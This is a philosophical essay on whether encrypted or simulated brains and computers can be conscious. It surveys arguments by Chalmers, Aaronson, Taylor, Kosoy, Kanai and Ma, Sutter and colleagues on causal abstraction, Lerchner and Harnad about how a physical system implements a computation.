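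The toy version isn't secure. For example, anyone who has a few encrypted zeros can look for their common factor. Secure schemes add small random errors and have to keep them from building up. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that every step of a homomorphic computation, not just the final answer, decodes to the corresponding step of the original, although the method is too slow for many practical uses.

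### A brain whose key is out of reach

In a 2014 talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. We encrypt a simulation of your brain and hide the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer appears only to turn random strings into other random strings. The question is whether it is producing your experiences.

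Aaronson explores a view on which an encrypted simulation probably isn't conscious, though he doesn't claim to know it is correct. On this view, a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. An ordinary digital simulation doesn't depend on such fluctuations, so it wouldn't be conscious even without encryption. If we built one that did, the fluctuations themselves wouldn't be encrypted and would leak information. So the answer on this view doesn't depend on where the key is.

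Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* describes the physicist Daniel Gottesman's version of the encrypted-mind thought experiment. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which lets anyone encrypt data, but not the secret key needed to decode them. She uploads her brain, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has a computer simulate her reading the emails. If the encrypted Alice is conscious, she presumably sees them in plain text. But she can't tell anyone outside what they say, because getting the message out would take as long as breaking the code.

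### Taylor's argument

In October 2025, Jessica Taylor, in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, turned Drucker's question into a step-by-step argument. She also names the people who would reject each step. The main steps are:

1. **Each physical state of the universe goes with exactly one mental state.** Chalmers agrees. Someone who thinks minds depend on a soul or some other non-physical influence would not.
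2. **A digital computer can be conscious.** Taylor supports this partly with the fading qualia argument. An opponent could hold that only organic matter can be conscious, or that brains can compute things no digital computer can.
3. **Secure homomorphic encryption is physically possible, even against quantum computers.** Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. An opponent could hold that the physical universe has enough computing power to break any such code.
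4. **An encrypted simulation is conscious if the key is beside it.** Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, a computer that another computer simulates. Suppose a company encrypts its emulated workers and decodes their work afterwards. The work might include papers about consciousness, and it would be odd if the company could get those without any experience taking place. An opponent would have to accept conscious computers but not encrypted ones.
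5. **Moving the key away makes no difference.** We can move it a centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. An opponent has to say that the experience stops at some particular centimetre, or that it fades with distance while the computer does exactly the same things.
6. **Destroying the key makes no difference.** Otherwise your experience could depend on something happening a light-year away that has no effect on you. It might even stop when someone destroyed the key and start again when someone else guessed it. An opponent has to accept this kind of dependence on distant events.
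7. **So some minds know things that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts.** An opponent could appeal to the past, when the key still existed, or deny that such a mind really knows anything.

Steps 5 and 6 follow immediately from Chalmers's definition, because the mapping is a mathematical relation and burning the paper with the key on it doesn't destroy that relation.

Taylor sees three ways to proceed from step 7. On the first, which she calls "mind exceeds reality", no one could efficiently work out the encrypted mind's experiences, even from a complete description of everything real. On the second, whatever underlies physics can compute more than physics can. We could break codes that creatures in a simple simulated world could not, and something might likewise be able to break codes that we cannot. On the third, reality contains information that physics leaves out,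 perhaps including facts about high-level patterns. The second and third would make strict physicalism false. Taylor finds the first the least intuitive and doesn't settle on an answer.

The first option is less strange than its name suggests, because a fact can depend entirely on physics without being quick to compute. If someone writes down a 2,000-digit number, the ink determines its prime factors, even if no computer today could find them. J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, likewise sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute the brain's contents efficiently.

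Taylor worries that an experience has to come from some process, and that a hard computation must happen somewhere. But the encrypted computer does carry out a process, because it produces each state from the one before, and it does so without searching. Only an outsider who wants to read the states has to search. Chalmers can therefore accept the encrypted mind and keep his law.

His law does become less simple. It would apply to the encrypted computer because one mapping out of an enormous number works, and nothing about any small part of the machine distinguishes that mapping from the rest. This makes his law look even less like a basic one, though it isn't a contradiction.

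### One secret bit

Step 4 depends on how much a code can change without changing the computation. The simplest case is a machine that holds one bit and flips it at every step. We pick a secret bit as the key. If the key is 0, we store the machine's 0 as a low voltage and its 1 as a high one. If the key is 1, we do the opposite. A NOT gate flips the voltage either way, so the machine runs without the key. Anyone who reads the wire needs the key to know which history it records:

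| Step | Voltage | Read with key 0 | Read with key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | high | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | low | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | high | 1 | 0 |

Both readings satisfy all of the machine's rules, including those about what would have happened from the other starting state. It might seem that a bridging law has to choose between them, because if 1 were pain and 0 were pleasure, the machine would be suffering at different times under the two readings.

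But this machine's organization can't make 1 the painful state. Each state leads to the other, so swapping them doesn't change the organization, and by Chalmers's principle both states must go with the same experience, if any. In a more complicated machine, pain might be the state that makes an arm pull back. The voltage that does this is then the painful one, whatever key we use to read it.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, make this a general requirement, holding that a computational property can matter to consciousness only if it survives every relabelling that preserves the system's structure, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the *x*- and *y*-axes. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, disagree, arguing that any computational description depends on choices of states, boundaries and mappings that the physical facts don't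 settle. Swapping labels is poor evidence for this, because it leaves the pattern of cause and effect unchanged. Shagrir's gates are better evidence, because his two readings group the voltages differently and pick out different patterns.

### When each bit fills many cells

Secure encryption does more than swap labels. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) describes a scheme in which every number becomes a whole row of numbers. Here is a miniature version, with the random errors left out. The key is the pair (3, 5), and to decode a row we take its first number, then subtract 3 times the second and 5 times the third:

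- (23, 4, 2) decodes to 23 − 12 − 10 = 1
- (34, 1, 6) decodes to 34 − 3 − 30 = 1
- their sum, (57, 5, 8), decodes to 57 − 15 − 40 = 2

No single number in the row carries the message, and a 1 can take the form of countless different rows.

Chalmers requires each part of an automaton to have its own physical region. The encrypted brain can meet this requirement if each bit has its own fixed row. The region for each bit is then bigger, and we need the key to tell which of its states count as 1. But some schemes save time by packing many values into one block of numbers, so that every cell in the block depends on all the values. The bits then have no separate regions, so an encrypted brain that uses such a scheme doesn't meet Chalmers's definition.

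It would be strange if someone's experience depended on which of these schemes a programmer had chosen. Chalmers already wanted to loosen the requirement to accommodate virtual memory. He'd have to loosen it further for packed encryption, to allow parts that occupy exactly the same place while still excluding the object with a clock and a dial.

### Two videos in one input

Wegloop and Vach use their toy scheme to argue that no computer can simulate conscious experience. With two keys, 3 and 5, a single stored number can represent two different bits:

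| Stored number | Decoded with key 3 | Decoded with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

We can therefore make one input that decodes to either of two files. Suppose one file is a video of someone asking "What is your name?" and the other is a video of a cat playing with yarn. The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program which responds exactly as a person would also has the experience that the person would have.
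2. We run the encrypted program once, on the combined input.
3. If we decode the output with key 3, we get the person's response to the question. So the run's experience is that of hearing the question.
4. If we decode it with key 5, we get the person's response to the cat. So the run's experience is that of watching the cat.
5. The experience depends only on the program and its input, not on how anyone prepared the input.
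6. Then the two experiences are the same, which they clearly aren't. So the supposition is false.

Wegloop and Vach think denying step 5 wouldn't help, because if an input's history mattered, we wouldn't know which of many identical inputs would produce the experience we wanted.

The weak point is the inference from one run to one experience. The input contains both videos, since every number in it stands for a pair of bits, one from each. Someone had to use both videos to choose the numbers. Ordinary encryption with key 3 could instead turn a 1 into 13, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and 3 isn't a bit.

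The arithmetic then works on both halves of every pair. In Wegloop and Vach's example, a small circuit outputs −1,223,600,000, which decodes to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. We could keep only the remainder after dividing by 15, which is 10, and both keys would still work. It's then obvious that the machine is running two simulations on shared wires, as in the four-band version of Shagrir's circuit. Wegloop and Vach note that the scheme could handle two video calls in the number of program runs that one call normally takes. If there are two simulations, there can be two subjects, one hearing the question and the other watching the cat.

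They consider this reply as a rule that a computation creates every experience we can interpret it as simulating, and object that almost any physical process would then create a vast number of experiences. In a shaking box of sand, for example, we could pick grains whose positions spell out the question now and the answer a moment later. But this matches only one input with one output. If the grains had spelled out a different question, we'd have no reason to expect the right answer to that one. The combined input passes this test. If we change the question, the result read with key 3 changes as the program requires, and the result read with key 5 stays the same.

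So Wegloop and Vach refute the view that each run has exactly one experience and that we can infer this experience from the run's decoded behaviour. Chalmers doesn't hold that view. He ties experience to organization and allows one machine to have several minds.

### Should the mapping be cheap to compute?

Causal conditions may not exclude every unwanted mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It notes that such results place no restrictions on the mapping, but one could restrict the mapping directly.

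A natural restriction is that the mapping mustn't do the computing. Taylor mentions Jeff Buechner's proposal to allow only computationally realistic interpretations, so that nobody can interpret a rock as solving a problem that no computer can solve. This would also rule out the dust, if finding the right grains takes as much computation as simulating the person.

Decoding an encrypted brain takes little computation once we have the key, but finding the key could take longer than the age of the universe. The encrypted brain therefore passes if we count only the work of using the mapping, but fails if we also count the work of finding it. The exception is when the key is lying nearby, in which case whether the brain has an experience again depends on a piece of paper.

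In a comment on Aaronson's post about black holes, Vanessa Kosoy argues that Alice would experience nothing inside the encryption. Her argument uses the "bridge transform", a mathematical rule from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* for deciding which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs. Alice's own model of physics and mathematics determines what would have been different. Since she can't predict how her choices would affect the encrypted numbers, they look random to her whatever she does, so by this rule her program isn't running. Kosoy allows an exception if Alice knows the key or has enough computing power to find it.

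This is more precise than a general appeal to computational difficulty, but it makes Alice's experience depend on what she knows. Two encrypted workers could do the same job and write the same complaints about it, yet only the one who had memorized the key would feel anything. That may be acceptable in a theory of what an agent should expect, but it's harder to accept in a law of nature, which would have to specify whose knowledge counts and how much computing power they have.

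The law would also have to set a limit. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows slowly enough as the problem gets bigger. But a particular brain with a particular key has a fixed size, so the limit would have to be a specific number of steps, and any number would look arbitrary.

### Should longer mappings count for less?

A sliding scale avoids the need for a limit. We could give each computation a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the computation off the physical facts, so each extra bit halves the weight. Adele Lopez suggests something similar in a comment on Taylor's post, saying that accounting for the mapping's complexity is enough in practice to connect physical states with a robot's knowledge. Tomasik also weights interpretations in a similar way.

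The dust would count for almost nothing, because the program would have to list where to find each new state, and the list would get longer with every moment of the person's life. For an encrypted brain with a 256-bit key, the program could include the key, which would make it 256 bits longer. The encrypted person would therefore count about 10⁻⁷⁷ times as much as an unencrypted one.

But if the key still exists, the program can look it up. Specifying a place within a metre of the computer, to the nearest centimetre in each direction, takes about 23 bits. Specifying one within a light-year takes about 182. Moving the key that far away could therefore reduce the person's weight by a factor of nearly 10⁴⁸ without any change to the computer. Taylor found this dependence on distance implausible at step 5, and here the rule itself produces it.

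Instead of containing a key or looking one up, the program could also try every possible key until one turned the numbers into an orderly simulation. For a long key, this program would be much shorter than one with the key written into it, so making the key longer would hardly reduce the person's weight. To prevent this, we'd have to count running time as well, perhaps by adding one bit each time the number of steps doubles. Trying 2²⁵⁶ keys would then add at least 256 bits. But whether to count running time, and how heavily, is another choice we'd have to make.

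The same is true of the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, which mathematicians can usually ignore when they compare longer and longer programs. But here we're comparing two particular brains, and a difference of 300 bits would more than cancel the effect of the key. The language used to describe the physics raises the same problem.

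It's also unclear what the weight measures. Tomasik can use it to mean how much to care about the encrypted person, and he doesn't need a fact about that person to justify it. A law of nature would need such a fact. The encrypted person complains of a toothache in the same words as the unencrypted one, and if they have the same organization, Chalmers's principle implies that their toothaches hurt equally. A law that gave one of them a weight of 10⁻⁷⁷ would have to specify what there was less of in that case.

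## Attempts to let a system's own dynamics decide what it computes, 2015–2026

A limit on decoding effort, or a penalty for long mappings, restricts the mapping regardless of how the physical system works. The restriction could also come from the system itself. If a system's own behaviour determines which of its physical states count as the same computational state, nobody has to choose a mapping, so the first step of a bridging law doesn't need an observer.

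### Computation as a kind of mechanism

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini developed such an account in his book *Physical Computation* (2015). As Ma and Kanai summarize it, a computing system is a mechanism that manipulates physical states according to rules that don't depend on what the states are made of. A stomach wouldn't qualify, because digestion depends on chemistry.

Whether we label a high voltage 1 or 0 is arbitrary, but the circuit's behavior determines which voltages count as the same digit. If the rest of the circuit responds in the same way to 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts, they are the same digit. This suggests that Shagrir's gate, which responds differently to low, middle and high voltages, has three digits, and that we get an AND gate or an OR gate only by ignoring one of the differences.

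Bishop and Nasuto accept that this improves on earlier accounts but deny that it removes the observer. They discuss the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that the parts of a computational model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. They think the rule excludes some models but still leaves an observer to choose the parts and boundary.

### What a mapping has to preserve

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem in practice when they try to determine which algorithm a trained network is running. Many of them use a theory called causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard turn it into an account of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

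They describe both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables that depend on one another. We can intervene on either by forcing some variables to take particular values. The mapping between the two must then pass a test. If we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, we must get the same answer as if we had translated the intervention and run the algorithm:

translate(run(network, intervention)) = run(algorithm, translated intervention)

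This is a more precise form of Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened in other states, but a lot depends on which translations we allow. Suppose the task is to judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether the two answers agree.

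In a different circuit, one part, D₁, checks the first pair, and another, D₂, works out the final answer directly from all four pictures. No part checks the second pair, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. We can therefore translate D₁ as B₁ and the agreement between D₁ and D₂ as B₂.

This translation passes the test if we allow complicated interventions. To set B₁ to "no" without affecting B₂, we have to hold D₁ at "no" and rewire D₂ so that it outputs "yes" exactly when the second pair doesn't match. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they doubt the algorithm is a good explanation of what the circuit does.

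They have good reason to allow some recoding, because trained networks usually spread each piece of information over many neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues looked for the picture algorithm in a network that had learned the task, they couldn't find it by sorting the neurons into groups, but they found it after rotating the axes so that each new variable was a weighted sum of neurons.

Chalmers requires each part of an automaton to have its own physical region. If he keeps that requirement, a network may not count as implementing the algorithm it has learned, but if he drops it, he has to say how much recoding to allow.

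### Triviality returns

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if we allow any reversible recoding of each layer. A network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we could with texts.
2. No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that would lead to it.
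4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

Roughly, a layer's state identifies the input because the layer loses no information about it, so the recoding can assign to that state whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. An intervention replaces one of these values with the value that variable would have for a different input. If no input produces the new combination of values, the recoding can pair it with any spare state of the layer that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

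Such a layer resembles the input memory in Chalmers's repair of Putnam's argument, and it leads to a similar conclusion. A rock still doesn't implement the algorithm, because it doesn't give the right outputs. But two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs would implement the same algorithms, however differently they work inside.

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible recodings on real language models. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to output the recipient's name, Juana. The algorithm being tested uses the order of the names to pick the person who isn't the giver. They swapped the information about name order between sentences and checked whether the model's answer changed as the algorithm required. With the most flexible recodings, it did so almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights.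 An untrained model hasn't learned to track who received the mango, so the recoding must have supplied the algorithm.

Rotations came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model, so we could avoid triviality here by allowing no recoding more flexible than a rotation. But some small networks that learn to repeat sequences store the symbols in a way that no rotation reveals, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a recoding should be. Their theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the recoding it describes, or that a recoding trained on some inputs will work on others. For one algorithm in the picture task, their recodings scored only about 50%.

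Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by keeping the permissive definition and setting stricter standards for a good explanation. In their view, a useful mapping should help us predict what the system will do with new inputs, and the right restrictions on mappings may vary with the system, the task and our aims. This is sensible for explanation, but a law of consciousness can't depend on what someone wants to explain. They also suggest that the best mappings use states native to how the system works, though a bridging law would have to define "native".

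### A state as a set of possible futures

*Canonical Functionalism* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) defines a system's states by how the system would respond to future inputs. For example, two settings of a lift controller's memory are the same state if the lift would respond the same way to every possible series of button presses from then on. It doesn't matter whether the controller uses relays or a microprocessor.

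Let *b*ₓ(*w*) be the output of a system that starts in state *x* and receives the series of inputs *w*. States *x* and *y* are the same functional state if *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every *w*. If we merge all such states and leave out any that the system can't reach, we get what Kanai and Ma call its canonical functional structure, without having to give the states any meaning.

The same merging turned a device counting pushes from 0 to 3 into the push-button lamp. Here too, any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure, as Kanai and Ma prove.

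We can see why with Kanai and Ma's two-bit machine, in which *x* takes *y*'s old value at each step, *y* becomes *x* XOR input, and the output is *x*. If the machine starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the possible histories of up to two inputs lead to these states:

| Inputs so far | *x*, *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
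| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The machine has four functional states, because the present output reveals *x* and the next one reveals *y*. A lookup table could have infinitely many entries, one for each input history. But the entries for "no inputs yet" and "0, 0" have exactly the same future behavior, so they merge. The other entries merge in the same way, until the table has the same four states and transitions as the machine.

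A complete table of a person's responses would also have the same canonical structure as the person. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on canonical structure must treat the table and the person alike, and that anyone who disagrees must name the property the table lacks. They don't claim that the table would be conscious. They say their view differs from behaviourism because it covers every possible response, not just the actual ones. But the behaviourism that worried Putnam was already about dispositions, so the difference is small.

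The result also depends on what we count as an input or an output. A technician who can read the lift's memory could easily distinguish two settings that passengers might never be able to tell apart. Kanai and Ma accept that different choices give different structures, and say that a theory of consciousness has to specify which interactions matter.

### When a system's states are its own

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma treat this first proposal as a special case that leaves out too much. They now allow intervening on a system's internal parts and taking readings from them. Two states are the same only if they would lead to the same readings after every admissible intervention and every series of inputs.

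They also distinguish implementing a computation, which they define much as Chalmers does, from realizing it. A system realizes a computation if the groups of physical states that follow the rules are also real distinctions within the system, which affect how it behaves when something disturbs it. Kanai and Ma call such a grouping an intrinsic partition, and it must meet five conditions:

1. Physical processes inside the system carry it from one group to another.
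2. Admissible interventions change the groups and the readings in a systematic, lawful way.
3. The structure stays the same if we rename the system's variables without altering how they affect one another.
4. Each group gets its identity from its causal role, not from a meaning that someone assigns to it.
5. The present group, the input and any intervention together determine the next group.

The fifth condition is the easiest to check. Suppose we group the two-bit machine's states by *x* alone. The states (0, 0) and (0, 1) are then in the same group, but the first leads to *x* = 0 and the second to *x* = 1. The current group doesn't determine the next one, so this isn't an intrinsic partition. Putnam's groups for the rock also fail, because a passing lorry could shake the rock into a state that is in none of them.

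More than one mapping can meet the conditions. In the four-band version of Shagrir's circuit, each wire carries two independent bits. We can group the voltages by either bit, and both groupings seem to meet the conditions. This needn't be a problem for someone who, like Chalmers, allows one object to have two minds, because both structures would exist whichever one an observer noticed.

It is harder to say whether the conditions exclude the recodings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. In the picture circuit, changing B₁ alone meant rewiring D₂. If rewiring is an admissible intervention, some very contorted recodings might count as the circuit's own states. If we may only set single components to particular values, most of these recodings probably fail the conditions. Kanai and Ma say that admissible interventions must belong to the system's own physical organization, but they don't give a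 test for this.

### Three devices with the same behaviour

Kanai and Ma compare three devices that behave like the two-bit machine. The recurrent device has one register for *x* and one for *y*, and overwrites both at every step. The unfolded circuit has separate components *x*₀, *y*₀, *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on, uses each one once, and matches the recurrent device only up to some fixed number of steps. The table stores the output for every history.

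Suppose they start with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 and every input is 0. They come apart only when we interfere with *y*:

| What we do | Recurrent device | Unfolded circuit | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Set *y* to 0 once, at the start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, if we set *y*₀ | there is no *y* to set |
| Hold one *y* component at 1 throughout | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, if we hold *y*₀ | there is no *y* to hold |

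The table is the clearest failure. Changing one of its entries would change the output for one history but none of the later outputs. To find *y* in the table, we'd have to sort the entries ourselves, and nothing in the table would respond to that sorting. Kanai and Ma add that a table could pass if its physical parts responded in all the right ways, but it would then be a mechanism of the right kind and not just a table.

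The unfolded circuit has a different component for *y* at each moment. To get 0, 1, 1, 1, we have to hold *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ all at 1. Kanai and Ma conclude that we can't match the interventions on the two devices one to one, so the devices have different structures even though they behave identically. This gives a functionalist a way to resist the unfolding argument without adopting integrated information theory.

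However, this depends on not counting "hold all the *y*'s at 1" as one intervention. If we allow interventions on groups of components, we can match every intervention on *y* in the recurrent device with one in the circuit, until the circuit runs out of components. Persistence also isn't an obvious dividing line for software. A program may alternate between two blocks of memory as it writes each new state, so that *y* keeps moving between them. It would be odd if that programming choice mattered to experience. Kanai and Ma leave open whether having a persistent component matters to consciousness at all, though it would according to theories that require feedback.

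### A theorem that follows from its definitions

On Kanai and Ma's account, a computer shares a brain's organization when each has an intrinsic partition and their states, inputs, interventions and readings match one to one. Each intervention on the computer must have an effect that corresponds to what the matching intervention would do in the brain. If the brain's body or surroundings are part of the relevant organization, the computer needs counterparts of those too.

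The preservation theorem then has a short proof:

1. Suppose that a conscious property, such as being in pain, depends only on a system's intrinsic structure.
2. If the computer realizes the brain's organization, the two have the same intrinsic structure.
3. So if the brain is in pain, the computer is too.

Kanai and Ma say that the theorem follows "almost immediately from the definitions, and this is by design." Everything controversial is in the supposition at step 1 and in the definition of realization. A biological naturalist rejects step 1, or says that metabolism belongs in the structure that the computer has to match. The theorem does show that calling something a simulation isn't enough to show that it lacks experience, because a machine that people interpret as a model of a brain may also have the brain's organization.

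The theorem doesn't depend on whether experience is physical. Kanai and Ma note that intrinsic structure might constitute experience or be connected to it by a separate bridging principle. So Chalmers could use their definition to make organizational invariance more exact.

They also offer an approximate version, which Chalmers needs because no computer model will match a brain exactly. Suppose we can measure differences in structure and differences in experience. If the difference in experience is never more than *L* times the difference in structure, then two systems whose structures differ by less than *ε* have experiences that differ by less than *Lε*. This is just as easy to prove. But nobody has a value for *L* or an agreed way to measure either difference. If tiny molecular differences can have large effects on experience, the measure of structure would also have to include them.

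### Does a computation need a reader?

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that any project like this one gets the relation between computation and consciousness backwards. He claims that physical processes are continuous, and that they become a computation only when someone sorts them into a finite set of meaningful states, which he compares to giving them an alphabet. He thinks only an agent that already has experiences can do this. If so, computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it.

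We could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the symphony backwards and upside down, or as a list of share prices. Nothing about the voltage makes one reading correct. Lerchner thinks adding a body doesn't solve this problem, because a robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers, and the program operates only on the numbers. He allows that consciousness might not have to be biological, since an artificial system might have the right physical dynamics, but running a program wouldn't be what made it conscious.

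Ma and Kanai agree with Lerchner that people supply the labels, but they reply that Lerchner treats labelling a circuit's states and identifying which voltages count as the same state as one activity. If you read the voltage as Beethoven and a friend reads it as share prices, no experiment on the circuit can show that either of you is wrong. But a claim that 4.8 volts and 5.1 volts are the same state of the circuit can be wrong, because the next transistor might switch at one voltage and not at the other, however people label them.

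Lerchner had anticipated something like this. He argues that when we pick out a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", we have already labelled it. That seems true of our description, but it doesn't follow that the state needs the description to have its effects.

Bishop and Nasuto, who support Lerchner, follow the philosopher Ernst Cassirer in separating signals, which are physical and have definite effects, from symbols, which have meanings. They say that a robot's program handles only signals. This distinction helps the reply, because Chalmers's law doesn't depend on what anything means and so needs only signals. Bishop and Nasuto also say that consciousness requires states to have some significance for the system itself, and they trace this significance to metabolism. If they are right, that is an objection to the second step of the law.

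Lerchner's argument has more force against the choice of interventions, because one could say that deciding what we may do to a system is another way of choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that this choice can also be wrong, since it may lead us to predict effects that don't occur. This rules out descriptions that make false predictions, but it doesn't tell us what to do when two descriptions both make correct ones.

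### Several grains at once

The two-bit machine has two such descriptions. We can sort its states by whether *x* and *y* match. An input of 0 preserves whether they match, and an input of 1 reverses it. So at this coarser grain, the machine is the push-button lamp, with an input of 1 as the push.

This coarser grouping meets the five conditions if the only interventions we allow are flips of a register, because flipping either *x* or *y* always switches between matching and differing. It doesn't if we may set *x* to 1, because that turns (0, 0) into a differing pair but leaves (1, 1) matching, so the group no longer determines what happens. The readings matter too, because we can't tell what *x* is from whether the lamp is on. Whether the lamp is one of the machine's own structures therefore depends on which interventions and readings we allow.

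Ma and Kanai admit that a system doesn't select its own boundary, states or interventions. Scientists have to choose these, guided by theory and experiment. After that, the system's behaviour determines whether a proposed grouping works, which is an advance over letting an observer assign the states at will. But if the earlier choices depend on the observer, the mapping does too.

Kanai and Ma call the remaining difficulty the grain-selection problem. A system can have several intrinsic partitions, and Kanai and Ma's conditions don't pick out one of them. They correctly say that this doesn't affect the preservation theorem, which applies at whatever grain we fix. But that doesn't help us decide whether a particular computer is conscious. Suppose the computer matches a brain neuron by neuron but not molecule by molecule. The theorem implies that the computer has the brain's experiences if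 neurons are the right grain, but implies nothing about its experiences if molecules are.

They mention several rules that could choose the grain, including integrated information theory's exclusion rule and maximizing effective information, a measure from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. To calculate effective information, we put the system into each of its states equally often and measure how much its next state depends on the one we chose. With the input held fixed, the two-bit machine scores 2 bits at the finer grain, because each of its four states leads to a different next state. The lamp scores 1 bit, so this rule favours the finer description.

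A coarser description of a noisy system can have more effective information than a detailed one. Suppose a device has four states. From any of the first three it jumps at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it always stays put. Its effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, the device has two states that always lead to themselves, and its effective information rises to 1 bit.

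So some rules don't leave the answer to taste once we have fixed the system and the interventions. However, different rules can give different grains for the same system, and Ma and Kanai concede that picking a rule depends partly on what one takes consciousness to be. They hope experiments will help, because theories with different grains make different predictions about which brain activity goes with experience. This may work for brain regions, but it's less promising for neurons and molecules, since a human brain has neuronal and molecular organization at once.

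Kanai and Ma allow that a system might be conscious at more than one grain, so a brain could have one experience at the level of its neurons and another at the level of its regions. This avoids an arbitrary choice of grain, but it again raises the question of how many minds one brain has.

Even with the grain fixed, Kanai and Ma have no general method for extracting the structure from a physical system, and their definitions so far cover only deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in discrete steps. They suggest using existing theories of consciousness as guides. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. Researchers could disturb the parts that seem to do this and see whether memory, report and control change as the theory predicts.

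The framework also doesn't specify which structures are conscious, and isn't meant to. Ma and Kanai apply their criteria to a Hopfield network, a simple network that stores patterns and settles into the nearest one when disturbed. It passes because its units affect one another and its response to a disturbance doesn't depend on anyone's labels. A bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes, fails only because it doesn't have several variables that constrain one another. Ma and Kanai don't think the network is a plausible candidate for consciousness. They say it lacks a model of itself, widely available information and continuity over time, but they leave it to other theories to show that consciousness requires any of these.

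## Which simulations and uploads would count

John Searle, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and many others have argued that a computer simulating a mind would only model thinking and feeling, however accurate the program, just as a computer simulating a hurricane doesn't get wet.

### Is experience like the weather?

Chalmers answers that whether a simulation has experiences depends on whether experience, unlike being a hurricane, is an organizational invariant, meaning a property shared by all systems with the same causal organization. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, adds that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer. For example, an emulator of an old pocket calculator running on a laptop really does add. The hurricane example therefore shows only that some properties don't carry over to simulations, and it remains open whether experience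 is one of them.

Kanai and Ma think the objection confuses duplicating a thing with realizing its organization. Simulated water doesn't duplicate H₂O, but it can dissolve simulated salt and make a simulated body float. Both sides accept that a simulated brain doesn't duplicate a biological one, but they disagree about whether experience requires a duplicate.

Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, replies that Chalmers confuses two senses of "causal structure". Harnad accepts that a computer can model almost any causal system, but a simulated furnace can't heat a real house, and nothing in a simulated solar system moves or exerts gravity. The computer's own causal structure is that of hardware running a program, not of planets attracting one another. It matches the planets only in that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, the equation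 *x*² + *y*² = *r*² captures the structure of a circle without being round. A virtual-reality headset can make the simulated planets seem to move, Harnad adds, but only to the person wearing it.

Harnad thinks people mistake simulated minds for real ones because only the person who has a feeling can observe it. We don't make this mistake about simulated planets, because we can see that they don't move. He says feeling may be a "dynamical" property, like heat or motion, which depends on the right physical process and not on the right program. The process needn't be biological, since a synthetic heart can pump blood. He also rejects the dancing qualia argument because other people can't observe feeling. Chalmers stipulates that the person behaves identically whichever circuit is running, so nobody else could find out even if all feeling stopped.

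Harnad's account of the simulated planets leaves out the fact that the computer has some of the solar system's causal structure. If we change the number that stands for the Sun's mass, the number that stands for the Earth's position will later change too, whether or not anyone interprets either of them. But the computer lacks the solar system's mass, and the question is whether feeling is more like mass or more like addition. Harnad shows that it could be like mass, and that we couldn't tell from behaviour. This shows that Chalmers hasn't proved his principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is false.

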